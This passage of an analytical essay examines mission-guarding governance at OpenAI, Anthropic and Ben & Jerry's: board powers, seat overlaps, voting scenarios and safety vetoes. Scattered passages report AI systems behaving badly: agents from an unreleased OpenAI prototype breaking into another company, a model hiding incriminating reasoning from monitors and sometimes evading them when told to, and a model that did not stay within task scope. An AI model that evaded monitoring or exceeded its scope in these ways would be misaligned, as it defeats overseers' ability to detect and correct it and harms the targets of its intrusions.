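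## What has OpenAI's 2025 agreement given its nonprofit board?

The agreement that OpenAI's nonprofit signed with California in October 2025 covers votes, vetoes and notice, but contains nothing to keep staff from leaving. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop it. Under OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable programmes. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the restructuring, called the final terms a "substantial improvement" on that plan but said they were still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

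California's terms are in the 2025 memorandum, and Delaware's are in a separate statement of no objection. Judging by the Delaware Department of Justice's published summary, the two sets of terms largely match.

### The powers and their limits

These are the main terms of the memorandum with the California Attorney General that affect the board's leverage. The limit in the first row comes from Not For Private Gain's account of the restructuring.

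| Subject | Power or duty | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's directors | The nonprofit alone appoints them, and it can remove them | Shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to one-third of the board in any 12 months |
| Major changes | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors | The nonprofit may give up the shares that carry this right |
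| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | It has an approval right over the company's safety-related actions and can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds allow | The contract that sets out the approval right is not public |
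| The committee's chair | He sits only on the nonprofit's board and may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees | He has no vote there |
| California's attorney general | The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares | He can object in court but has no veto |

The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N. Suppose every ordinary share carries one vote and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, votes its original 26% stake against removing a director. The other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach the two-thirds required for removal. If they removed a director for putting the mission first, they still couldn't choose a replacement who would put profit first.

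The memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide when, "if ever", to give up the Class N shares. So an agreement meant to preserve the nonprofit's control also lets the board surrender it. The board would probably have to notify the attorney general first, because giving up the shares would presumably change who controls the company. He would then have three weeks to seek a court order.

The duty to consider the mission alone applies only to safety and security. On everything else, the company's directors balance the mission against shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain regretted that lobbying falls outside the duty, and later asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. The committee may or may not have had the right to review that contract, depending on how OpenAI defines a safety decision.

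If California believes that the nonprofit has broken the agreement, it can sue in San Francisco's Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines, so the court would have to decide what to do about a breach. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review a transaction that requires notice. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available four times a year.

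The lawyer who signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf was deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company. This was probably convenient and may have been harmless, but independent counsel would end this kind of arrangement. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board now has its own lawyers, and OpenAI has not said publicly.

### Why do the same people sit on both boards?

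The Foundation appoints the company's directors to carry out its mission and can remove them if they don't. But in October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, so the decision to remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission would fall mostly to those directors themselves.

| 2026 | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Only on the Foundation's board |
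| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before July | 8 | 7 | 1 (Zico Kolter) |
| After the July appointments | 10 | 9 | 1 (Kolter) |
| After the September appointment | 11 | 9 | 2 (Kolter and Paul Christiano) |

The two directors who joined in July were David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses. The announcement also mentioned their philanthropy but did not explain why they needed to sit on both boards.

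OpenAI does not appear to have published a reason for the overlap. When the news site CalMatters asked in October 2025 how OpenAI would protect the Foundation's independence, the company did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

There is a reasonable case for having some directors sit on both boards, since they hear about the company's plans directly and make a deadlock between the boards less likely. Parent companies often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board, but this works best when the parent owns the whole subsidiary. Otherwise, as at OpenAI, the directors also have other shareholders' returns to consider.

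The memorandum's main remedy for divided loyalties is a yearly training course on directors' duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach it. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can keep the two roles separate.

Critics also object to the directors' business ties. Nubank and BNY are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card*, also by campaigners, points to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. None of this proves that a director put private interests first. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

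### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation added Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum, the Foundation had a year from the restructuring to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano joined about seven weeks before that deadline. California's text specifies a "current" director, and Christiano was not a director in 2025, so a strict reader could argue that one of the shared directors should have left the company's board. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors not be on the company's board, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

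From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He later worked on testing AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says he will keep an advisory post with the government but recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all evaluations of models. In comments under his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that he held no OpenAI shares.

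In the statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Some readers welcomed having someone with his views on the board. One critic argued that his association with OpenAI would discourage him from speaking honestly about AI companies.

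Like Kolter, Christiano can attend meetings of the company's board but can vote only on the Foundation's board, where he and Kolter are outnumbered nine to two. Their votes can still matter. Suppose the company's board consists of the nine directors who sit on both boards, both boards decide by simple majority, and everyone votes. If the nine split five to four against dismissing the chief executive, he keeps his job. But on the Foundation's board, the four could join Kolter and Christiano and win six to five. They could then replace one of the five on the company's board with someone who supported the dismissal.

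Before Christiano joined, the same split would have produced a five–five tie on the Foundation's board, and the dismissal would have failed. But the two directors who sit only on that board can change the outcome only when the vote is close. If the shared directors split six to three against the dismissal, the Foundation's board would also reject it, by six to five.

### Who decides whether to release a model?

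Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision on a release, acting on advice from the Safety Advisory Group. This group of employees assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, as Stokel-Walker explains.

The Safety and Security Committee comes in only after that, so it has a veto, and a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. But the memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right". If that means what it normally would, the company must wait for the committee to agree. The difference matters most when the committee lacks the time or information to decide before the launch date, because the company could then release the model if the committee has only a veto, but not if its approval is required.

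Outsiders can't tell which of the two applies, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of September 2024. The memorandum ties the approval right to that resolution and to the committee's earlier practice. The committee began as an advisory body in May 2024, with Altman as a member, according to OpenAI (2024). He left it that September.

It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends to training and internal tests. Its explicit power to halt something applies to releases. Its wider authority over the safety of "model development" could include training, but again the details are in unpublished documents. A commenter on Christiano's statement thought most of the danger comes from training and internal use. The Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an unreleased prototype, supports this.

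The committee's own authority could change too. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making material changes to that authority, which implies that the board can make such changes. The company's directors hold nine of the board's eleven seats.

OpenAI could settle some of this in its revised Preparedness Framework by requiring the committee's written approval for every major release and for any large training run that carries a serious risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the revision was under way in August 2026.

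The committee may be the main enforcer of the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with EU rules. Not For Private Gain considers it narrower and weaker, partly because it mostly covers models released to the public. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the Frontier Governance Framework, but the committee may be the only body with clear authority to insist that OpenAI keep promises made only in the Preparedness Framework.

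### The committee in the summer of 2026

In August and September 2026 OpenAI made several decisions of the kind that the committee exists to oversee.

| Date | Decision | Who announced or explained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Pause internal work on the Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | The company |
| 18 August | Pause some training for two weeks and hold the largest run for longer (until 28 August) | The company, and Altman on social media |
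| 1–3 September | Classify Astra as critical in cyber operations, judge its safeguards sufficient and release it | The company, including two executives who briefed reporters |
| Late September | Temporarily halt training of some of the most advanced models | The company |
| 28 September | Shelve the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems |

OpenAI told Axios about the first pause (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Altman explained the second pause by writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities outstripped safety work (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pauses and the judgement that Astra was safe to release as things "we" did, and does not mention the committee.

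The committee may well have been involved in the five decisions, since OpenAI was briefing it on the Hugging Face attack and said the committee would oversee the investigation. But OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee proposed any of the decisions, approved them in advance or learned of them afterwards.

The pauses would not prove much about the committee's power even if the record were complete. A veto matters when management wants to go ahead and the committee does not, but in August and late September management itself announced that it was stopping. It may have stopped because it expected the committee to intervene, which would be a real effect of the veto. Or it may have stopped for its own reasons, of which it had many after AI agents had broken into another company.

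The release of Astra comes closer to testing the board's powers because management wanted to go ahead. The board had good questions to ask, since the framework still did not say what safeguards a critical model needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found that Astra followed safety restrictions more reliably than the earlier model.

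The committee evidently did not stop the release. It may have examined these findings and reasonably concluded that the safeguards were good enough, or it may have demanded changes before the release. Christiano had no part in the committee's decision, since he joined six days after the release.

He was on the committee by the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but there is no public evidence that he or the committee caused this. OpenAI said it shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Jain said that OpenAI set "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developers' conference (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*), so OpenAI accepted some embarrassment. The commercial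 cost was probably modest, because OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is still Kolter's May 2026 testimony about the two delays it had requested. He was describing earlier decisions, and his public testimony did not establish how much the delays hurt the company. This matters because management can accept a two-week delay to a minor model more easily than the loss of a flagship product.

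### Assessments after one year

The attorneys general naturally described the deal favourably when they announced it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. His office's investigation of the Hugging Face attack may show how firmly he intends to enforce them.

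Most of the detailed assessments come from campaigners. In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, the coalition Not For Private Gain found OpenAI compliant with five of its 20 commitments and presumed compliance with eight more. It rated one as partly met, three as undecided or uncertain, and three as potentially noncompliant. The last three concerned support for the nonprofit, the independence of the company's directors, and the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The coalition included that duty because it thought the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and avoidable, but employees can make bad decisions about safety without putting profit first.

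The coalition also found it encouraging that the committee had used its power to delay models. The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

Ellen Aprill, a retired professor of tax law who is not part of either campaign, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can rarely tell how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

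The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain wants the first report to state when the committee has delayed or halted a model, what resources the committee has, and when it learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. Christiano has written that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge the committee that way.

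### What would have been different in 2023?

In some respects the nonprofit's board had more formal control in 2023 than it has now. It governed the whole business directly and could dismiss the chief executive itself. Today the company has its own board, so the nonprofit would have to act through those directors or replace them.

The agreement first gives the attorneys general a signed list of commitments to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI. They had neither in 2023, though they could already have acted under charity law. If the Foundation's directors let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, California can sue for breach of the agreement as well as breach of the directors' general duties. The threat of a suit also lets a director who wants to resist management argue that giving in could be illegal.

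The second addition is the committee's power over individual releases. In 2023 the board's strongest option was to dismiss Altman. If the committee delays one model, the chief executive stays and most of the business carries on, so employees and investors have much less reason to revolt.

But a veto over releases would not have addressed the directors' complaint about Altman's candour, and California's enforcement powers would have been too slow for a five-day crisis. The memorandum does not require 21 days' notice before most of the nonprofit's directors are replaced, as they were in the settlement that ended the crisis. Delaware's summary mentions advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover such a replacement. If it does not, staff and investors could again pressure the Foundation's directors into resigning before either attorney general had been officially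 told.

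## What power does Anthropic's trust have after the company's flotation?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill three of the company's seven board seats alone, and needs other people's consent to fill a fourth. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust could fill all four alone. It owns one share, which pays nothing and lets the trustees elect these directors. Its power depends on how many directors it can elect and who can take that right away. The trust has much less power than the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint every director of OpenAI's company. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general negotiated terms for it like those in the 2025 memorandum.

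### Who are the trustees?

Shareholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, but the public can't, even though it might suffer most if a powerful AI system went wrong. In its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the trust. The law already let Anthropic's directors weigh the public's interests, but nobody could replace them for failing to do so. Anthropic had written an earlier version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, as a committee, and spent two years looking for weaknesses in the design before the committee was due to elect anyone.

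The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now elect their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers.

One-year terms let the trustees drop a colleague who has stopped doing the work, but they also make the trust easier to capture. If three of the five trustees sided with management, they could replace the other two within a year by declining to re-elect them.

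Trustees receive no shares, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, they lose nothing when their company's share price falls. However, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. A trustee who wants to keep such a well-paid post therefore has some reason not to upset the colleagues who vote on it.

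Two of the first five trustees left within a year. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, called it "pretty concerning" that the trust had replaced neither man.

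By July 2026 the trust had four members: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who had just joined (Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). A month later Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A waiting period before trustees can take jobs at the company would make sense, as it would for a board's staff.

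The trust was left with three trustees. If they decide by majority, two of them could determine how to vote the share that elects much of the board. None of the three made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Similarly, thezvi concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### How the trust got its seats

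In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The increase to three would come on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch expected the trust to gain its majority in November 2024.

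Anthropic's investors had asked a year earlier whether an OpenAI-style crisis could happen at the company. Time reports that Brian Israel, the general counsel, told them it couldn't. He was right at the time, if only because the trust could elect just one of the five directors.

The trust was slow to use its new seats. It appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 (Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025)). By October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them the trust's, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held two of the four. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, held the third; loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen him. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. So the trust had the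 right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only half of the sitting directors.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus divides votes among five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing the "Class T directors", and generally nothing else |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders control | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
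| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Without Class F, the founders would have little voting power, because selling shares to investors had left Dario Amodei with about 2% of the company and each of the others with roughly the same. Financial Express puts the seven founders' holdings at about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, or roughly $141 billion at the listing price of $83. They have pledged to give 80% of this to charity, but like OpenAI's nonprofit directors, they may still want to have more money to give away.

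### What happens if the seventh seat is empty?

The prospectus says the Class T directors will be a majority of the board. This sounds as though the trust can outvote the founders whenever it likes, but the seats are not all alike. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, gives the breakdown:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Shareholders elect three others, and the founders' 50.1% decides those elections.
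- The trust nominates a seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which may deny the trust its fourth director. The Standard explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company", and that Anthropic counts as one because the trust can elect most of its board. This exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

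If the committee refuses its consent, the seat could stay empty, leaving each side with three votes. A tied motion ordinarily fails. Before the listing, though, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to loops. Public accounts of the prospectus don't settle whether this rule survived, which matters because it could determine whether a tied motion passes.

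The table assumes that everyone votes, that the trust's three directors agree, and that the other three oppose them. The weaker safety policy represents any decision that needs the board's approval.

| Seventh seat | Can the trust's directors dismiss the chief executive? | Can the other three approve a weaker safety policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filled by someone who sides with the trust | Yes, 4–3 | No, 3–4 |
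| Filled by someone who sides with the founders | No, 3–4 | Yes, 4–3 |
| Empty, no tie-breaking vote | No, 3–3 | No, 3–3 |
| Empty, chief executive breaks ties | No, because his conflict of interest leaves the tie in place | Yes, on his casting vote |

An empty seat is therefore enough to protect the chief executive's job. The tie-breaking vote would let the founders get their way on most matters, whereas the trust could at least block what they want if there were no such vote. The trust's directors might also be unable to hold a vote if the other three stayed away, because Delaware's default rule requires a majority of all seats, including empty ones, for a valid meeting.

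Under the consent rule, once the seventh seat is filled, the trust can't remove a director who starts siding with the founders, and the founders can't remove one who sides with the trust. Each side would probably hold out for someone it trusts, so the seat is likely to go to a compromise candidate. But if the founders prefer a deadlock to the available candidates, they can wait.

The trustees also can't dismiss Amodei themselves, because their only formal power over him is through the board. If the directors they elected wouldn't act, the trustees would have to replace those directors and then try to win a fourth vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told AP that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes the outcome of such a clash as one of the less clear parts of the structure.

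Directors elected by the trust probably agreed to the consent rule. Under the charter that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024, changing the Class T provisions required approval from at least 75% of the board, as well as a shareholder vote. If that rule still applied in 2026, five of the six directors had to approve, including at least two of the three elected by the trust. Filling Kreps's old seat over the summer would have given the trust another vote in that negotiation.

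### After the founders leave

Class F lapses about three years after the number of founders at Anthropic falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, relaying an earlier report, says instead that the lapse depends on whether three founders keep a minimum number of shares. Both conditions may apply.

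Public shareholders would then decide who fills the three general seats. The board would also become staggered, with its seven directors divided into two groups of two and one of three. As long as the trust kept its seats, the staggered terms would mainly slow investors trying to replace the other directors. If Class T no longer existed, they would also delay a hostile buyer, who could win at most three of the seven seats at the first election.

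Staggering directors' terms could weaken the trust if it had to wait for a term to end before replacing a director it elects, because it could then replace only one or two a year. The prospectus says the trust can generally remove these directors as well as elect them, and it will need to keep that right once terms are longer.

### Who can change or end the trust?

Accounts of the trust's power differ, partly because it depends on two documents. Anthropic's charter sets out what the Class T share can do, and a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. The agreement was still private in early October 2026, loops reports.

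| When | Who could change or end the trust's powers | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Trustees and shareholders together; trustees and directors together, until the trust could elect a majority; or a large enough supermajority of shareholders alone | Morley and colleagues |
| 2024 | For the charter, a set threshold of shareholder votes and at least 75% of the board | *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* |
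| October 2026, before the listing | For turning the Class T share into an ordinary one, the trust itself and supermajorities of several share classes | loops |
| After the listing | Founders and employees together | thezvi |

The Class T share is strongly protected under both readings of the charter, but its independence depends on the trustees who vote it. If a supermajority of shareholders can rewrite the trust agreement, they could change how the trust chooses its trustees without touching the share. For this reason, loops presumes that any way of dismantling the trust is in the agreement.

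Class F could make it easier for the founders to assemble a supermajority. Suppose the agreement required 75% of all votes, a hypothetical figure, and Class F counted towards it. The founders would start with 50.1% and need about half of the remaining votes. Before the listing, when they held roughly 14% of the shares between them, they would have needed about 71% of everyone else's votes.

However, outside investors have at most 49.9%, so they could no longer reach any such threshold without the founders. In 2023 the obvious threat to the trust was a group of large investors who had tired of it. The founders can now block such a group, but the trust depends on the founders' goodwill instead. This protection from investors may be part of what the trust's side got in return for accepting the consent rule.

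If thezvi is right, employees have a real say in whether the trust survives, and their Class E shares may exist partly to give them that say. This would be a better safeguard than leaving the decision to the founders alone, but most employees own shares in the company and work for its managers.

Lawsuits are a less drastic way to put pressure on trustees. The company can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. AI Lab Watch initially feared that this was a loophole, but later heard from an independent person that it is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. Even so, trustees who made a costly decision for the mission might have to defend it in court against the people who lost money.

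The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who doesn't share the mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But without the trust, no mission-guarding board could replace directors who neglected that legal duty.

### Money, advice and information

The trust's share has no economic value, so the trust has no financial stake to protect, but it also can't sell stock to hire analysts or pay for a lawsuit. It relies instead on an agreement that lets trustees request any resources or information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

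OpenAI's nonprofit has a stronger version of this right, because the nonprofit's own board decides what is reasonable. If Anthropic's management called a request for ten engineers excessive, the trustees would have to argue or go to court. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any staff who work for the trust. For three part-time trustees, knowing which documents to request is probably harder than making the request.

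The trustees would also need a law firm that doesn't work for the company. Two of the three lawyers who described the trust's design are partners at Wilson Sonsini, and the prospectus lists lawyers from that firm as counsel to Anthropic. This isn't improper, but the firm could hardly advise the trustees in a dispute with its client. It is not publicly known whether the trustees have their own firm.

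Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The charter that AI Lab Watch read required five days' notice of share transfers, and only for shares carrying at least half of the votes. AI Lab Watch's author would have preferred a threshold closer to 2%. At OpenAI, California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice.

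Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but does not give them a veto. Three directors could block a transfer that needed the board's approval by tying the vote, if the seventh seat was empty and the chief executive had no casting vote. Otherwise they would need a fourth vote within five days. Notice of a model transfer is still valuable because the weights would be almost impossible to recover once someone else had a copy.

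The trust mostly advises on safety. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 required management to share its main reports on a model's dangers and safeguards with the board and the trust before going ahead, but did not require the trust's approval. Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, so directors chosen by the trust review safety problems first. Neither man has a background in AI research, and Anthropic has not given the trust anything like the veto over releases that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

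### Powerless, or cautious by design?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, when little about the trust was public, that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms that nobody outside Anthropic could check. In the author's view, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Reading the charter later reassured him only slightly, because the crucial details were in the trust agreement.

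When Anthropic announced the trust, it called it an experiment and argued that people rarely get a design like this right on the first try. It planned to phase in the trust's power and to raise the majority needed to override it as the company learned more and its technology became more dangerous. A board that nobody can correct has its own dangers. The law professor Jesse Fried made that complaint about the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, whose members, he told Fortune (2026), "couldn't easily be removed" however much damage they did to the parent company.

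This defence is reasonable for the 2023 design but less so for the listing. Anthropic's models are far more capable than they were in 2023, so by the company's own reasoning the trust should now be harder to restrain. Instead, the number of seats it can fill alone has fallen from four to three. The founders may, as the company could argue, share the trust's mission and be better placed than investors to protect it, but the trust would have little reason to elect directors if the founders could always be relied on.

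The trust's power depends on who opposes it. It is well protected against outside shareholders, at least while the founders want to keep it. If all seven founders are united against it, the trust can replace its own three directors, ask questions and complain in public, but it probably can't dismiss the chief executive. Its votes would matter most if the founders disagreed. If one of the other three directors joined the trust's three, they would have the four votes needed to dismiss the chief executive, whoever held the seventh seat.

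There is no public record of the trust opposing management. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to concentrate on extreme events and leave everyday decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone, so three years without public opposition may mean only that no such event has happened. It could also mean that the trustees settled disagreements privately or missed something.

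## How have mission guardians fared outside AI?

Guardians in other industries have longer records than OpenAI's board or Anthropic's trust. Four had some of the protections proposed for AI companies: an independent board at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, Meta's Oversight Board, and a company that holds one special share in Thomson Reuters.

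### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the brand. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain the unusual terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Nine of the 11 seats went to independent directors, who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them. The board could also block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged harmful to the brand.

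Unilever kept control of finance and operations. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors in good faith, and every employee ultimately reported to that person. The board therefore had no staff of its own, even though its seats were secure.

For two decades both sides kept their disagreements private. The board says it saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the chief executive wanted to close in 2008.

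In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. The company announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner, Avi Zinger. The chief executive added to the announcement a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to this. They didn't control the company's website, so they sent their objection to NBC News.

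Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever in July, after the deal had closed. It later alleged that Unilever was also withholding the independent directors' pay and money meant for charities.

A settlement that December provided $5 million for human-rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Her choices needed Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever rejected the first two groups, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked more donations and four attempts to speak about Israel on social media.

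Unilever then used the powers it had kept. In 2025 it removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever. The board said Unilever had punished him for supporting the company's activism. The contract required Unilever to consult directors about choosing a chief executive, but it had only "informed" the board of the change, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. That June Unilever also stopped paying about $5 million a year to the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

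### How the directors lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct. They resigned instead, leaving only the two directors appointed by the owner.

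The independent directors had always elected their own successors, so after the last of them resigned it was unclear who could choose new ones. In August 2026 Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, selected with the help of a search firm. They have backgrounds in civil rights and economic and environmental justice. Cohen called their appointment improper. A spokeswoman said Magnum was not involved in the appointments, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reports that the board had five members by late October.

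The courts have not settled the dispute. A federal judge dismissed major parts of the 2024 lawsuit in August 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), but several claims about corporate control and money survived (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Magnum, a party to the bitter dispute, has since accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

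The charity's position is no clearer. In July 2026 it said its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In August the company signalled that it would replace the charity. The $5 million a year is less than 0.1% of Magnum's revenue, which The Independent's *Owner of Ben & Jerry’s shrugs off dispute while ice cream profits melt* puts at €7.9 billion. Losing the money could close the charity, but paying it would make little difference to Magnum.

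Magnum's chief executive has called the dispute "noise" and said investors had priced it in. Ben & Jerry's founders are exploring a sale of the brand to an employee-ownership plan, but Magnum says it is not for sale (Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*). Cohen, one of the founders, said he could only try to raise public pressure on Magnum.

Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. A spokesperson quoted in Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* listed recent stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, and a flavour tied to a campaign against authoritarianism. Cohen says the brand has shied away from criticising the Trump administration. The two sides agree that the brand still has a social mission but disagree about who decides what it may say.

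### Can a guardian do too much?

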